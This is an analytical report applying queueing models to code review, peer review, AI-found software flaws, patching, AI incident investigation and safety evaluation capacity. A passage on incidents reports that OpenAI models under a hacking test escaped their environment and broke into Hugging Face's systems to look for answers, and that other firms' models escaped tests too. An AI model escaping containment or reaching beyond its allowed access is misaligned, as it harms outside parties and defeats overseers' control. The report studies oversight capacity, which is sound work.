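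The most direct test is therefore to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch before and after a firm adopts agents. The firm could re-examine a random sample of approved changes or plant known errors, comparing changes of similar size and difficulty. If reviewers catch the same share as before, review takes longer but still works as a safeguard. If they catch a smaller share, review has become both slower and less effective.

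Firms could also trace outages and security flaws to the pull requests that caused them, and record how busy the reviewer was at the time. Counting such incidents per release would show whether users are worse off. This would take longer than re-examination because serious incidents are rare.

Neither test would show by itself that load is the cause. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers through busy and quiet weeks, ideally with pull requests assigned at random, much as Frakes and Wasserman followed patent examiners through promotions. Firm-wide averages can't isolate the effect of load, because a firm that adopts agents changes the volume of code, its quality and the number of reviewers all at once. Chen and Stratton's results therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction that reviewers under load check less, but they do show that an organization can add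 review labor and accept delay, a response the worst scenarios leave out. The company that He and colleagues studied fits the prediction better, but the patent evidence is much stronger than the evidence from either study.

Woodruff worries about what managers will do with a number like 341.4%. They can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help a person understand a change quickly. They can also let more code through automatically or set a target for approval times. Either approach shortens the average approval time, and a manager who watches only that average can't tell which one was used. Automated reviewers are another option, but in the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), using them was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

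### Papers have a deadline

A pull request can wait for weeks, but a conference has to decide on every paper by a fixed date, so excess papers can't build up as a backlog. Organizers instead have to find more reviewers, give each of them more papers, or accept lighter reviews.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 15,671 main-track papers in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025, a 38% increase. It had roughly 20,500 reviewers in 2025, so at four reviews per paper, each reviewer would have had to write a little over four on average.

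Conferences can recruit on this scale because most reviewers are also authors, and some conferences now require authors to review. Patent offices and courts can't do this, because an applicant can't examine patents and a defendant can't judge cases. But recruiting authors works only as long as the number of authors grows as fast as the number of papers. If AI lets each researcher write twice as many papers, each researcher also has to review twice as many, with no more time to read them.

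Some reviewers evidently have AI write their reviews. In November 2025, *Nature* reported an analysis of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of them entirely. Detection software makes mistakes, and a reviewer may read a paper carefully and then have AI write up her judgment. The estimate is therefore a sign of how reviewers save time, but weak evidence of how well they read.

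NeurIPS has twice tested how reliable its decisions are by having two separate committees review the same sample of papers. In 2021 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them, and repeating the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The result in 2014 was similar, even though submissions grew more than fivefold in between. So growth alone did not make the decisions noticeably more arbitrary, perhaps because they were already so arbitrary. Both experiments took place before AI tools could draft papers and reviews, and they measured whether reviewers agreed, which doesn't show that the reviewers were right.

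Where nobody reviews work before publication, readers have to judge its quality themselves. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined.

The preprint server arXiv, which screens papers but doesn't referee them, limits arrivals. Its monthly cap restricts only the most prolific submitters, so the total can keep growing if more people submit. Its ban on unrefereed review and position papers in computer science reduces its moderators' work, but authors who want to post such papers must first send them to a journal or conference, where they join another queue.

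## Are software flaws found by AI being fixed as fast as they are reported?

A preprint server can turn away a paper without doing much harm, but an unread report leaves a software flaw in place, where attackers may also find it. In 2026 AI systems made flaws much easier to find, so security now depends more on how fast people can check and fix them.

The best public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. About 50 partner organizations use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also uses Claude models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Only the open-source work has public counts.

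### A chain of queues

Each suspected flaw passes through several queues. It starts as a candidate, meaning a crash or suspicion that Claude has produced and no person has checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report. The report goes to the maintainers, the people responsible for the project's code, who assess the flaw themselves and, if they agree, write and release a patch. Some reports skip the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

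Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported without a check | 3,225 |
| Reported in total | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

No one had checked or reported roughly 28,000 of the candidates. About 4,100 more had passed the check but had not been reported to the maintainers, although some of these were already known. Of the flaws that had been reported, 4,458 had no known patch.

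In a chain of queues, each stage passes work on at the rate it arrives or the rate the stage can process it, whichever is lower. The chain therefore can't finish items faster than its slowest stage, and extra capacity anywhere else only moves the backlog. Human checking, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step, limits how many flaws the company can report. But if the outside firms doing the checking doubled their output, the maintainers would mostly have a longer queue.

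A slow early stage also limits the load on later ones. In May some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), its teams now consider how busy maintainers are before contacting them. But maintainers can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. Skipping the outside check instead moves work from the security firms to the maintainers, who then spend longer on each report. This check has been skipped for 63% of reports.

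### Nearly four years of work?

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the dashboard's first counts of reports and patches, for 22 May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the same day, gives the number of candidates. Together with the November counts, they give average rates over 164 days:

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average per day |
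|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

At that pace, patching the 4,458 unpatched flaws would take nearly four years, even if no more reports arrived. Maintainers also received more than 21 reports a day, because that figure excludes the many Anthropic reports that were later found to be duplicates of each other.

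The four-year figure may be misleading, however, because fixes come later than reports, and the usual convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But this lag can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have been patched more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat higher, since some of the early reports may have been duplicates.

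Some fixes are also missing from the count because maintainers may patch a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing, and the report then stays in the backlog although nobody intends to work on it.

By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, but only 22 (2%) of the other 1,066. They were evidently fixing the serious flaws first, so the backlog is less dangerous than its length suggests.

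Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that holds for all flaws, Little's law implies that at 3.2 patches a day, maintainers are working on only about 45 flaws at any time, across 680 projects. Nearly all the rest are waiting or abandoned. The two-week average probably covers only flaws that maintainers did patch, which makes patching look faster than it is. Each project also has its own queue, so some will clear theirs within weeks and others may never clear them.

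Organizations that pay people to fix their own code are much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and that users of Claude Security, a product Anthropic sells to companies, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The Claude Security users patched about 100 flaws a day, compared with 3 a day in the open-source program. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The bottleneck therefore depends as much on who pays for repairs as on how hard they are.

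### 629 fixes or 217?

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, counts far fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. The total had risen by only 15 since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, points out that the two totals measure different things. The figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while 217 covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings. The ledger gives a flaw's details only after its disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a patch, and this delay probably explains much of the difference. If so, the 15 extra fixes since September reflect the pace of publication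 more than the pace of repair.

VulnCheck also calculates that 0.6% of all candidates have been fixed, although most of them never reached a maintainer. By Anthropic's count, 12% of reported flaws have been fixed, which is still low.

The ledger contains roughly 1,650 duplicates, which Anthropic defines as duplicates of its own findings. In another argument, VulnCheck misreads them as evidence that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The concern about delay is still reasonable, because a long wait gives others time to find a flaw first, and the later report then wastes the maintainers' time.

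KIberblick notes that VulnCheck ends its critique with an advertisement for its own products. Anthropic has an interest too, and outsiders can't check most of its counts. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The dashboard's 94.2% rate of valid findings covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have checked.

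KIberblick runs a small search program and verifies each flaw before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Its average of eight reports per project is about the same as Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports per project can't explain the difference in fix rates. The difference might come from better checking, easier flaws, or more time to fix them.

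### How better reports made curl's queue worse

The developers of curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over networks, have described in unusual detail how maintainers handle reports of flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described a security team of seven that received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took hours to days and usually involved several people.

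Many reports at that time were worthless. People submitted AI-written reports of flaws in functions that did not exist, with invented crash records. The curl project had paid rewards for valid reports since 2019. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the payments would stop at the end of January to discourage bad reports.

The worthless reports almost disappeared that spring, but the total kept rising. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15 to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI, and far more of the others described real bugs than before. Developers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend, so better AI tools are a more likely cause of it than the end of curl's rewards.

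By late May, the team was getting more than one report a day. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was spending almost all his days on them and that his wife had started to worry about his working hours. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) described several days in October with about ten new reports each.

The reports also took longer to handle because they were better. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, explains that the fix is usually quick, but deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability takes hours to days, and longer for higher-quality reports. Maintainers can reject a report at once if it cites an invented function, but they may have to understand the code before they can tell whether a plausible report describes a harmless bug or a dangerous flaw.

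Suppose ten reports arrive each week, and the team needs one hour to dismiss a worthless report and eight to assess a plausible one. If one report in ten is plausible, the team needs 17 hours a week. If nine in ten are plausible, it needs 73 hours for the same number of reports. If the number of reports then doubles, it needs 146 hours, more than eight times the original load.

Finding flaws has become very cheap. Stenberg quotes a calculation by Contrast Security, a software security company, in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labor, not including the cost of fixing any flaws.

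On 5 November, curl received 45 reports in a single email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the team found that 41 of them described real problems, of which 36 were ordinary bugs and five were minor vulnerabilities. The team confirmed so few vulnerabilities partly because it had recently raised its standard. Three of the other reports did not describe bugs, and the fix suggested in the fourth would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg passed the reports to his colleagues over several days to spread out the work. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs still had no fix.

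The project can hardly refuse such reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that ignoring accurate reports because AI helped write them would leave users exposed. The project also can't simply dismiss minor flaws, because if it won't issue a public record for a real vulnerability, someone can appeal and have another body issue one.

The curl team has instead tried to share the work. Since 26 October it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, which is why serious flaws stay private. The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, a form of admission control that applies to proposed changes but not to reports of flaws.

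### The public database stops trying to keep up

Publicly disclosed flaws get a CVE record, a numbered entry in a shared international list. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that one count of records for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November and another was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the 2026 records to Anthropic, about 0.5%, so Glasswing accounts for a small part of the total. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searches by many people and companies.

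In its National Vulnerability Database, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity scores and lists of affected products to records of reported software flaws, which security teams use to decide which patches to install first. NIST completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020 (NIST, 2026). Between January and mid-November 2026, NIST could have completed only a little over a third of the records published in that period if it had worked at its 2025 pace.

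On 15 April, NIST stopped trying to analyse every record. It now gives priority to flaws that meet certain criteria, such as those in critical software, and analyses others on request if it has time. It also moved its existing backlog, apart from the newest records, into a category called "Not Scheduled", which shrank the official backlog without those records being analysed. This triage is defensible, since NIST had always started with flaws that attackers were known to be using, but NIST warns that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws.

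Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said that the ability to keep up "is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on adapting its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) to AI-driven discovery (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

### Patches that fail, and patches that break things

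If maintainers are the slowest stage, AI could write the patches as well as the reports. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for this. But the patches need checking too. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with Hoodlet, who heads a research group at the password-manager company 1Password, about a study in which about half of AI-written patches failed. He and his co-authors chose six very severe flaws, all less than two months old, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training.

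Six flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better than those the team began testing in May. Still, the result fits what happened at curl. A few of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often people had to work out the fix themselves.

If half of all patches fail and people catch every failure, each flaw takes two attempts on average, which doubles the number of patches to check. If they miss a failure, the flaw leaves the backlog but stays in the software. Fixes can also produce new reports. Stenberg writes that whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for anything the fixes missed and for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code.

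A patch that fixes one flaw can break something else, so organizations test patches before installing them. In May, Anthropic advised them to shorten this testing because attackers were getting faster. The volume of patches has since been very large. Hendrix and Faler (2026) mention in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos.

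In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the NSA linked outages to hasty repairs of flaws that AI had found. The evidence for this link is still weak. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) says the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade, which may not have been a security fix. Large systems also failed after updates long before AI, so a cluster of outages in one week doesn't prove that rushed patching has made them more common.

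### Why the wait matters

A long queue of unfixed flaws is dangerous mainly because attackers can use the same AI tools to find them. Even after a patch is released, users remain exposed until they install it, and the patch itself can reveal where the flaw was. Installation is therefore a final queue, which Anthropic's dashboard doesn't include.

Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of finding any particular unpatched flaw. The chance that they find it before it is patched is about 1.4% if the patch takes two weeks, 31% if it takes a year, and 75% if it takes nearly four years. The 0.1% is invented, and the real daily chance surely varies a great deal between flaws.

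Most flaws never lead to a known attack. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. According to KIberblick, the share of all publicly recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. The number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited has too, from roughly 700 to 1,400. Neither VulnCheck's figure nor KIberblick's covers flaws that are still secret. Because attackers exploit so few flaws, prioritizing the ones they are most likely to exploit does more for safety than reducing the total.

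The flood may also be temporary. Many of the flaws are years old, and each fix leaves one fewer to find. Hendrix and Faler cite a November report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, sees signs that the flood of patches has peaked. Stenberg also expects the flood to slow eventually, though in October he expected no decrease for several months. But developers keep adding new flaws as they write new code, and machine-checked proofs, which can rule out some kinds of flaw in advance, still cover little of the world's software.

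If Anthropic's reports fell from 21 a day to one and maintainers kept patching 3.2 a day, they would still need more than five years to clear the backlog, assuming they meant to fix every flaw.

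## Can AI incidents be investigated as fast as they occur?

An AI incident has already done harm or nearly done so, unlike an unpatched software flaw, which does no harm until an attacker finds it. The cause of an incident will usually produce more incidents until somebody removes it, including while the investigation waits.

Suppose 10 new causes appear each month across an industry. Each stays active for three months after its first incident and produces two more incidents a month in that time. By Little's law, 10 × 3 = 30 causes are active on average, and they produce 60 repeat incidents a month. With λ for new causes per month, r for repeats per active cause per month, and W for the time a cause stays active,

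repeat incidents per month = λ × r × W

If W doubles to six months, there are 60 active causes and 120 repeat incidents a month. Including first incidents, the monthly total rises from 70 to 130. The increase comes from people taking longer to fix AI systems, but someone who saw only the total would probably conclude that the systems had become less reliable.

W runs until the cause is removed, which can be long after investigators understand it. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing and US regulators learned within weeks that software reacting to a faulty sensor had pushed the nose down. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157, while Boeing was still working on a fix. Regulators then grounded the fleet, which prevented further accidents but left the fault in place. An AI company can likewise switch off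 a feature, reducing r to zero while it looks for the cause.

Repeats also take up investigators' time, because somebody has to recognize each one as a repeat. Suppose a team has 600 hours a month, needs 40 hours to find and fix a cause, and needs two hours to identify a repeat. Suppose also that 10 new causes appear each month and each active cause produces two repeats a month. With 30 active causes, the repeats take 120 hours, and the team has time to fix 12 causes. With 60 active causes, the repeats take 240 hours and the team can fix only nine, so the number of active causes keeps growing. This happens whenever there are more than 50 active causes. One bad quarter can push a team past that number, and the team will then fall further behind even if new causes appear no faster than before.

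Real causes are less uniform than this. AI companies replace their models often, and some faults disappear with the old model before anyone has explained them. Others come from the training method or from how people use the product, and persist in the new model. The repeat rate also grows with use, so if a product's users double, a fault in it will produce about twice as many incidents.

### What the incident databases count

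The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, gives a number to each event that its editors accept, mostly from press reports. The numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Together with the ranges that Atherton (2026) gives in *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's quarterly summary, they show how fast entries have arrived:

| Period | New entries | Per month |
|---|---|---|
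| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The monthly rate has risen by more than three quarters in about a year, faster than the 50% annual growth that Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* for 2022 to 2024.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger, software-based monitor. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest item was dated 10 November, and about 19,565 when its newest was dated 2 December. It therefore grew by roughly 29 a day, or 14 times the AI Incident Database's rate. The gap is partly due to the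 monitor's broader definition, which includes hazards, or events that could plausibly lead to harm. The item from 2 December is a Dutch company's lawsuit over the data used to train ChatGPT.

Both projects count arrivals but not finished investigations, so their data can't be used to calculate how many causes are still active. They also mix cases that need very different responses. About half of the 148 entries from May to July concern people who used AI for fraud, political deception or fake images, and such cases are often a matter for the police. Only 11 fall under AI agents and cybersecurity.

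At least nine more involve false citations, quotations or other AI errors in legal documents. Lawyers have known since 2023 that these errors occur because language models invent sources and people file them without checking. More investigators would not help, because these cases lack a remedy that people actually use.

### Why reported incidents are not all incidents

An event has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognize it as an AI failure. A record has to exist and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

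The losses compound from one filter to the next. If each filter lets through 70% of events, about 12% reach the database, and if each lets through 80%, about 26% do. That change would more than double the number of entries with no change in the number of incidents, so a rising count is weak evidence that AI systems are causing more harm.

The editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July come from Kosovo, because Atherton followed up reports of fake election videos there, then worked backwards through the local press. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched, not how often harm occurred. The same batch also includes a wrongful arrest in 2021 and an earthquake warning system that failed in 2023. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent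 large, English-speaking companies.

The way reports are grouped can make the incident count too high or too low. If software fails to recognize that two articles describe the same event, it counts the event twice. But a single entry in the AI Incident Database covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Both databases group reports by event, so neither directly shows how many events share a cause.

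In the summer of 2026, it became clear that even AI developers had missed incidents. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. During a test of hacking ability, the models had escaped from a closed computing environment and looked for the answers. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly identified similar incidents, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, at other firms.

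By November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) was citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The count had grown partly because people searched for cases they had overlooked, but new incidents also occurred. In late October, agents under evaluation by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organization. If poorly contained tests are the common cause, they were still causing incidents three months after the most famous case.

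### Who receives the reports, and must anyone investigate?

Three laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. Only California's duty applies today to the cases in this table:

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
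| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death, 2 for widespread or infrastructure cases | 24 hours if life is in danger | 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Recipient | National authorities, sometimes the EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Official duty | Evaluate systems that appear risky | Review developers' reports | Summarize incidents each year from 2028 |

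The European rules cover high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices. AI CERTs, a training company, lists the deadlines in the table and adds that authorities have seven days to react to a report. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The reporting duty applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it will have little effect before those dates.

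The EU comes closest to requiring an official investigation. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. The authority checks whether the system complies with the law, which may not explain why an accident happened. The Act leaves investigating the incident to the provider, the company that put the system on the market.

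Separate EU rules already require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The office is allowed, but not required, to evaluate these models and appoint outside experts. It had a little over 125 employees in 2025, and incidents are a small part of its work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice committed developers to supplying the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

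California requires much less. Under SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports through a confidential portal at its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review the reports, but the reporting provisions do not specify staffing or require the office to find an incident's cause.

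Few incidents qualify under the law. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Mission Local, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The state's attorney general still opened an investigation under his general powers.

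New York and Illinois use the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a new office that can make rules and require more information after an incident. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to report. Wiley doesn't mention a duty to investigate the cause or how many staff the office will have.

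California may go further. In November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that are not yet law but would expand incident reporting, require independent checks throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown.

### How aviation investigators handle their caseload

Unlike these offices, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a legal duty to find out why accidents happen. It is responsible for investigating the roughly 1,200 civil aviation accidents in the United States each year. Its roughly 400 employees also cover railways, roads, ships and pipelines. A major investigation usually takes one to two years. If the average aviation case took one year, about 1,200 would be open at any time, by Little's law.

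The board copes by varying the depth of its work. When a small private plane crashes, its investigator may rely on photographs, records and local inspectors instead of visiting the site, and may publish only a short report. When an airliner crashes, the board sends a team of specialists in areas such as engines, weather and human performance. It generally reserves the deepest investigations for accidents that kill many people or whose lessons could apply to many other flights.

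At about three accidents per employee per year, an agency would need some 240 people to examine everything that enters the AI Incident Database, and about 3,500 for the OECD's list. The comparison is crude because many entries need no technical investigation and the board's staff also do other work. But it suggests that an agency investigating AI incidents would have to choose its cases carefully.

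One recent inquiry was much faster. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the researchers' report on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Three dozen such inquiries, at 18 person-days on site each, would take 648 person-days, about a year's work for three people. Preparation and writing would add to that, and few people have the necessary skills, but the time required is not enormous.

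The short inquiry left out much of what an accident board would examine. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess the safeguards or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, and US law bars its reports from lawsuits for damages to keep safety findings separate from decisions about compensation.

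Investigators of AI incidents have some advantages. They don't have to recover wreckage from the sea. They can read what the system did step by step if the developer keeps good logs, and they can run the same model again under similar conditions to see whether the failure recurs. Both depend on access, which the company granted voluntarily in the OpenAI case.

### Does a reporting duty help if nobody investigates?

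Aviation offers a strong argument that AI incidents can be investigated as fast as they occur. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a hill after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The disaster helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and its analysts issue warnings without fully investigating each case.

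Reports can also reveal patterns that no single case would show. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incidents into 14 themes and tracks which ones receive a growing share of coverage. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models classify entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk. Because both start from press reports, a theme may rise only because journalists have become interested in it. Mandatory reports would be a better basis for trends, provided companies had to report near misses as well as disasters.

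*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, also argues that governments risk locking bad policies into law if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait, and that evidence from developers can help them choose. The summer's events fit this view, since OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery of other cases before any public investigator had explained the first.

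But disclosure worked because other developers could read about the incident and check their own systems. California's law keeps reports confidential. The state may share them with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list rival developers. From 2027, those developers will get an anonymized annual summary. If incidents are reported at random times of year, the average wait for the next summary is six months. With 10 new causes a month, the state would on average know about 60 causes that had not yet been disclosed to other companies that might have the same problem. The summary may also be too general to identify the cause.

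*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information does not by itself lead to learning or reduce risk, and calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". In the model at the start of this section, a report has no effect unless it shortens W or lowers r. In the OpenAI case, the most useful finding for prevention was that software monitoring the models' written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. A report containing only the few lines that California requires would probably not have included that finding.

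A weak reporting duty may discourage companies from looking for incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that monitors its systems less has less to report. A regulator that receives no reports can't tell whether there were no incidents or companies didn't look for them. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law also gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

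Requiring AI developers to report incidents can improve safety even without public investigators, if the developers also have to find the cause and other companies hear about it quickly. The EU's approach comes closer to this than California's, though a company that investigates itself has an interest in finding a harmless explanation. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the emergency is over, so that paperwork doesn't delay the repair. They also want governments to have investigative powers and enough expert staff to use the information. Even a small team could then examine a few serious cases in depth and check whether companies' explanations are reliable.

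## Is safety research falling behind AI capabilities in the same sense?

An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong, but safety researchers are supposed to finish before it does. People who say that safety research is falling behind have in mind roughly a process in which each gain in capability creates new safety problems. For example, a model becomes able to help with a weapon, or learns to recognize when someone is testing it. Researchers have to solve these problems before the model is in wide use. If new problems appear faster than researchers solve them, the unsolved ones pile up like unreviewed pull requests.

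Nobody has counted safety problems as they appear or as researchers solve them, so both the arrival rate and the service rate are unknown. The available figures are proxies: how capable models are, how often better ones come out, how long testers have to evaluate them, and how many people work on safety.

### How fast are capabilities growing?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Thirteen reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. The average gap between records was 66 days until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and 44 days after that. The total number of releases grew more slowly, from 33 models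 in Epoch's data for the first half of 2025 to 41 for the first half of 2026.

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. At the faster rate, it grows sevenfold each year. By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time was about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

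These readings have become less reliable as the models have improved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against trusting any measurement above 16 hours. The test suite has only 31 tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The results also depend more on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered the results of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

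METR also has a queue. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so covering all 41 models from the first half of 2026 would have taken 41 to 82 weeks of work in a 26-week period. METR does not try to cover every model, and says it has limited capacity and may skip releases entirely. Its list of models without a time horizon includes GPT-5.5, whose Pro version set a record on Epoch's index.

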